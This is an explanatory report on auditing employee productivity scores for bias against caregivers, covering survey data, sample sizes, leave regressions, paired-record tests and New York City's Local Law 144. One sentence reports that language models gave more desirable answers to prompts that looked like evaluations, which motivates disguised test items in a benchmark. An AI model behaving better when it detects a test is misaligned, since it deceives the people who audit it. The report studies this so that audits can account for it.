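When some caregivers don't disclose their caring duties, the error in the audit depends on which ones they are. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers, of whom 300 are caregivers. Half of the caregivers reach the pass mark, compared with 60% of the other 700, but 100 caregivers say in the auditor's survey that they have no caring duties. If those 100 pass at the same rate as other caregivers, the measured gap shrinks only from 10 percentage points to about 9. But if they don't disclose because they are already struggling, and only 30 of them pass, the pass rate is 60% for caregivers who disclose and 56%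 for everyone else. The auditor would wrongly conclude that caregivers do slightly better than their colleagues.

Leave codes, the labels that payroll staff attach to absences, avoid this problem because the employer already has them. However, they miss caregivers who use holiday to provide care or never take time off. In the United States, they also miss many workers who care for relatives not covered by federal leave law, such as grandparents and in-laws. SHRM found that, among workers who look after someone aged 65 or over, 13% care for a grandparent and 8% for an in-law. A single code for family and medical leave can also group caregivers with people who were ill themselves.

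An auditor can instead count insured dependants, as the researchers at HCL did, but this count identifies many parents and few people who look after adults. Workers also supplied the information to get health cover, not to help their employer study their performance, and in Europe the GDPR generally prevents an employer from reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose.

A third party can reduce the privacy risk of a survey by holding the data. It collects the answers under code numbers, receives the scores from the employer under the same codes, and returns only group totals. Workers may answer more honestly if their manager can't see what they wrote. Totals for small groups can still reveal information about individuals. If one report shows 12 caregivers in a team, six of whom passed, and the next shows 11, six of whom passed, anyone who knows which worker left in between can infer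 that the worker was a caregiver who failed.

| Source | Caregivers it misses | People it may wrongly count | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Those who fear the consequences | Those with very light duties | Managers see the answers |
| Leave codes | Those who take no formal leave | Workers who were ill themselves | The codes reveal illness in the family |
| Insured dependants | Most carers of adults, and parents insured elsewhere | Parents of adult children who need no care | The employer reuses health-plan data |
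| Survey held by a third party | Those who distrust the third party | Those with very light duties | Totals for small groups identify people |

For most employers, the best source of data on caregiver status is probably a survey held by a third party, which can add leave dates from payroll. This information must stay out of the score. If caregiver status were in a scoring model's training data, the model could learn to penalize caregivers directly instead of through proxies. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which proposes an audit method for recruitment software, uses protected traits only as inputs to the audit.

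### Comparing pass rates by caregiving and sex

The simplest test compares selection rates for an outcome that matters to workers, such as receiving a bonus or avoiding a warning. It should compare at least four groups, because comparing all women with all men can hide a large gap for mothers, as in the four-fifths example.

Suppose 60% of workers without caring duties pass, among both women and men, compared with 45% of female caregivers and 55% of male caregivers. Caregiving is then associated with a pass rate 15 percentage points lower for women and 5 points lower for men. Comparing caregivers with other workers matters most where the law protects caregivers as such, while comparing female and male caregivers matters most for a sex discrimination claim.

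Many employers are too small for this test. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, here to detect a difference between pass rates of 60% and 50%, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if there were no real gap, about one audit in twenty would still report one. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so four audits in five would detect a real gap of this size. The terms in the second bracket reflect how much pass rates vary by chance.

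An employer therefore needs about 385 caregivers and 385 other workers. Comparing female with male caregivers requires 385 of each, so an employer whose staff is one-tenth male caregivers would need a workforce of 3,850. Testing whether caregiving lowers women's pass rate by 10 points more than men's, as in the example above, requires about 770 people in each of the four groups.

With 50 caregivers and 50 others, an audit has about a 17% chance of detecting the 10-point gap. The gap would have to be about 27 points for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A small employer that finds no significant difference has learned very little, and should report the margin of error instead of announcing that the score is fair. Adding months of data helps less than it seems to, because the same people tend to pass or fail each month.

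Missing answers add to the uncertainty. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) used hiring data to calculate how high or low a group's selection rate could be if everyone with missing information belonged to it. An employer can narrow the range because it knows the scores of the people who didn't answer. Suppose 50 of 100 known caregivers pass, as do 120 of 200 people who say they have no caring duties. Another 50 people don't answer, and 25 of them pass. If the caregivers among them are exactly the 25 who fail, the pass rate for caregivers is 24 percentage points lower than for other workers. If they are exactly the 25 who pass, it is 7 points higher.

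People who have already quit are even harder to account for. Suppose the insurer starts the year with 100 caregivers, of whom 50 would pass, and 100 other workers, of whom 60 would. If 20 of the failing caregivers resign before the auditor draws the data in December, 50 of the remaining 80 pass, or 63%, and caregivers seem to do better than the other workers, at 60%. Departures on this scale are plausible. In SHRM's survey, 14% of working caregivers had changed jobs for more flexibility in the past year because they lacked support with caregiving. Safety+Health's *Most family caregivers find it hard to balance those duties with work* reports a survey by the non-profit AARP and S&P Global, in which 16% of workers who look after another adult had stopped working for a period because of their caregiving.

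An auditor comparing the pass rates of caregivers and other workers should include everyone employed at the start of the period, use the last score of anyone who left, and compare resignation rates as well. Even then, pass rates can't separate the effects of leave, slower work and missing records, or show whether caregivers tend to hold jobs with harder targets.

### Following scores before, during and after leave

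An auditor who has monthly scores can compare workers with themselves. This removes lasting differences between people, such as skill. The method resembles Healy and Heissel's study of Marines, except that the event is a period of leave instead of a birth. A regression estimates the changes for everyone at once:

score(i, t) = worker(i) + month(t) + b₁ × before(i, t) + b₂ × during(i, t) + b₃ × after(i, t) + error(i, t)

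Here i is a worker and t is a month. The variable "before" equals 1 in the three months before a worker's leave, "during" equals 1 in months that contain leave, and "after" equals 1 in the six months that follow. Each equals 0 otherwise. The auditor drops later months, so the baseline is the worker's scores from more than three months before the leave. Colleagues who took no leave have 0 for all three variables.

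| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| worker(i) | The worker's usual level |
| month(t) | Whatever affected everyone that month, such as a software failure |
| b₁ | Change shortly before leave |
| b₂ | Change in months with leave |
| b₃ | Change after the worker returns |
| error(i, t) | Everything else, including luck |

For example, the claims handler usually scores 98%, but her score falls to 80% in the month of her father's operation. Her colleagues' scores fall from 100% to 97% that month because the claims database was down for a day. Her score falls by 18 points, but she would probably have lost 3 of those anyway, so her contribution to b₂ is a drop of 15 points.

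The regression is most informative when the auditor runs it on two versions of the score. The results might look like this, in percentage points:

| Score | b₁ (before) | b₂ (during) | b₃ (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks ÷ fixed target | −1 | −19 | −6 |
| Tasks ÷ available hours | −1 | −1 | −6 |

The drop during leave almost disappears once the auditor divides by available hours, so the unadjusted target caused nearly all of it. The 6-point drop after workers return appears in both rows. Either they worked more slowly or the software missed some of their work, and the auditor would have to check a sample of finished files to find out which. A b₁ of −10 would have suggested that scores were already falling before anyone took leave, perhaps because a parent's illness was getting worse.

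This test can miss or understate effects on some caregivers. A caregiver who never takes leave ends up in the comparison group, and if her score is also falling, the test understates the effect on caregivers who do take leave. Someone who takes two hours of leave every afternoon has no clear "before" and "after" to compare. And b₃ is estimated only from people who returned and stayed, so it will understate the effect if those with the largest drops resigned.

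An auditor can easily understate the margin of error by ignoring repeated measurements, since twelve months of scores from one person contain much less information than one month from each of twelve people. Another easy mistake is to use a simple regression when workers take leave at different times. The regression can compare someone whose leave is about to start with someone who has just returned, and if the returning worker's score is still recovering, the estimate is wrong. The auditor can avoid this by comparing leave-takers only with colleagues who took no leave or had not yet taken it.

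### Testing the system with paired records

An auditor can test the scoring system with pairs of invented records rather than wait for workers to take leave. The records in each pair describe the same month of work with one difference.

| Pair | First record | Second record | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 160 hours, 160 tasks | 32 hours of leave, 128 tasks in the other 128 hours | Same score |
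| Interruption | 160 tasks with steady activity | The same 160 tasks with a 15-minute gap every afternoon | Same score |
| Time of day | 160 tasks, all before 5pm | The same 160 tasks, 40 of them after 8pm | Same score, unless the job requires cover at set hours |

Testing a fixed formula takes only one pair for each feature, because the formula always gives the same answer. An employer with 40 staff can therefore run this test, even though it has far too few workers to compare pass rates. The test also doesn't require information about who is a caregiver. Testing a trained model takes many pairs, because a late-night login might lower the score of someone with few completed tasks and make no difference to someone with many.

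Audits of language models also need repeated runs, because the same prompt can produce different reviews. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used the paired method on applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district. It found moderate differences by race and gender, which largely held when the researchers changed the application materials or the wording of the task.

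Other results depend more on how the test is set up. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) describes two earlier résumé tests of the same version of ChatGPT. Researchers found extensive gender and racial bias in one test. In the other, researchers found discrimination by pregnancy status but no gender or racial bias. An auditor who tests only for sex bias could therefore miss a penalty for pregnancy, and perhaps one for caregiving.

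Earlier researchers also found that models gave more desirable answers to prompts that looked like evaluations. Partly for this reason, *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how language models allocate money, includes versions disguised as real requests for aid. An auditor of performance reviews should likewise use records that look like the employer's own, and hide the changed detail among ordinary ones.

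Audit results also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a paired test of 14 models. The only 2023 model favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, while every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. An employer should repeat its audit whenever its supplier changes the model.

Testing a formula with invented records can reveal a 20-point penalty, but it can't show how many workers receive the penalty or whether managers overrule the result. The test also covers only the patterns the auditor thought to include. For example, an auditor who doesn't test what happens when a colleague closes a caregiver's file under his own login will miss any problem this causes.

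### Looking for an equally useful score with a smaller gap

Once an auditor finds a gap, the employer will want to know whether it could avoid the gap without making the score less useful. Looking for a way to do this also produces the evidence that a worker or employer would need in a dispute over a less discriminatory alternative.

The auditor and employer first agree on what "useful" means. If the insurer wants to know how well people work when they are available, it could have experienced staff check a sample of files and estimate each person's finished work per available hour. The auditor then calculates several candidate scores for the same workers and compares each score with those estimates. In this invented example, agreement is a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

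| Candidate score | Agreement with checked work | Caregivers who pass | Others who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month (current score) | 0.60 | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks per available hour | 0.70 | 54% | 60% |
| Tasks per available hour, weighted by difficulty | 0.72 | 56% | 60% |
| Customer ratings | 0.35 | 59% | 60% |

Customer ratings have the smallest gap but are much less useful, so the auditor rejects them. The weighted version has the smallest gap of the scores at least as useful as the current one. Its remaining 4-point gap may reflect slower work.

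The benchmark largely determines the outcome. If the insurer used managers' past ratings, and those ratings followed monthly totals, the current score would appear most useful because both contain the same penalty. An auditor who tries 50 candidates will also find a few that do well by luck, so the best one needs a second check on data from a later period. Gerchick and colleagues mention a deliberate version of this problem, "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or model that gives the most flattering result. Agreeing on the benchmark, the pass mark and the smallest acceptable level of usefulness before anyone sees the results makes such selection harder.

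### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is one of the first laws to require audits of employment software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify the people the tool assesses. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

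The law would cover few uses of a productivity score. The law does not require an audit if the insurer uses the score to pay bonuses, issue warnings or dismiss people. If the insurer uses it for promotions, the law applies only if the score replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

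The audit resembles the comparison of pass rates, but it compares groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. It leaves out caregivers, although the city's discrimination law protects them. An employer can publish a very poor result and still comply, because the audit law sets no minimum.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose half of the insurer's caregivers and half of its other staff score above the median, but 20% of caregivers fall below the 85% warning line, compared with 5% of other staff. The required ratio would be 1.00, even though caregivers receive warnings at four times the rate of other staff. An audit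 should compare the groups at the cutoffs the employer uses.

The law also leaves open whether the auditor should examine only the tool or the whole decision, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. An audit of the software alone would miss a manager who treats a mother and a father differently when they have the same score.

### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. None focused only on promotion tools, and nearly all reported results only for the groups the law requires. No published audit appears to have tested caregiver status or a productivity score, although employers may have run private audits that they had no duty to publish.

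More than half of the audits contained at least one ratio below four fifths. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. This is weak evidence about mothers, because the averages cover all women.

In 83% of the audits, the data were missing some applicants' race or sex. About one report in six used invented test data instead of real results, and some auditors had generated the scores at random, so those scores couldn't show how a tool treats anyone. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same product. Pooling would help with small samples of caregivers, but it can hide one employer's unusually strict pass mark or its failure to enter leave dates.

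It is hard to tell how many employers are breaking the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) searched for audits and found only 13 separate reports, according to Gerchick and colleagues. But employers have so much freedom to decide whether their tools are covered that a missing report doesn't prove a violation. For example, an employer can publish nothing on the grounds that its managers make the final decision.

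### Enforcement and changes in 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement system "ineffective". The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about automated hiring tools never reached the department.

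Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. That refusal is a serious problem for a worker who has never seen her score and has nothing specific to complain about.

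Enforcement may become tougher. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. But no change in 2026 appears to have extended the required audits to caregivers or to decisions about bonuses, discipline and dismissal. In September, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still described the law as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring.

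Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws cover more groups, such as disabled and pregnant workers, and measure differences across the whole range of scores. Adding caregivers would be difficult because employers already struggle to provide complete data on race and sex, which many routinely ask about, and would have to start almost from nothing on caregiving. A law could more easily begin by requiring tests with paired records, which would reveal an unadjusted target or a penalty for evening work without requiring employers to ask workers about their families.
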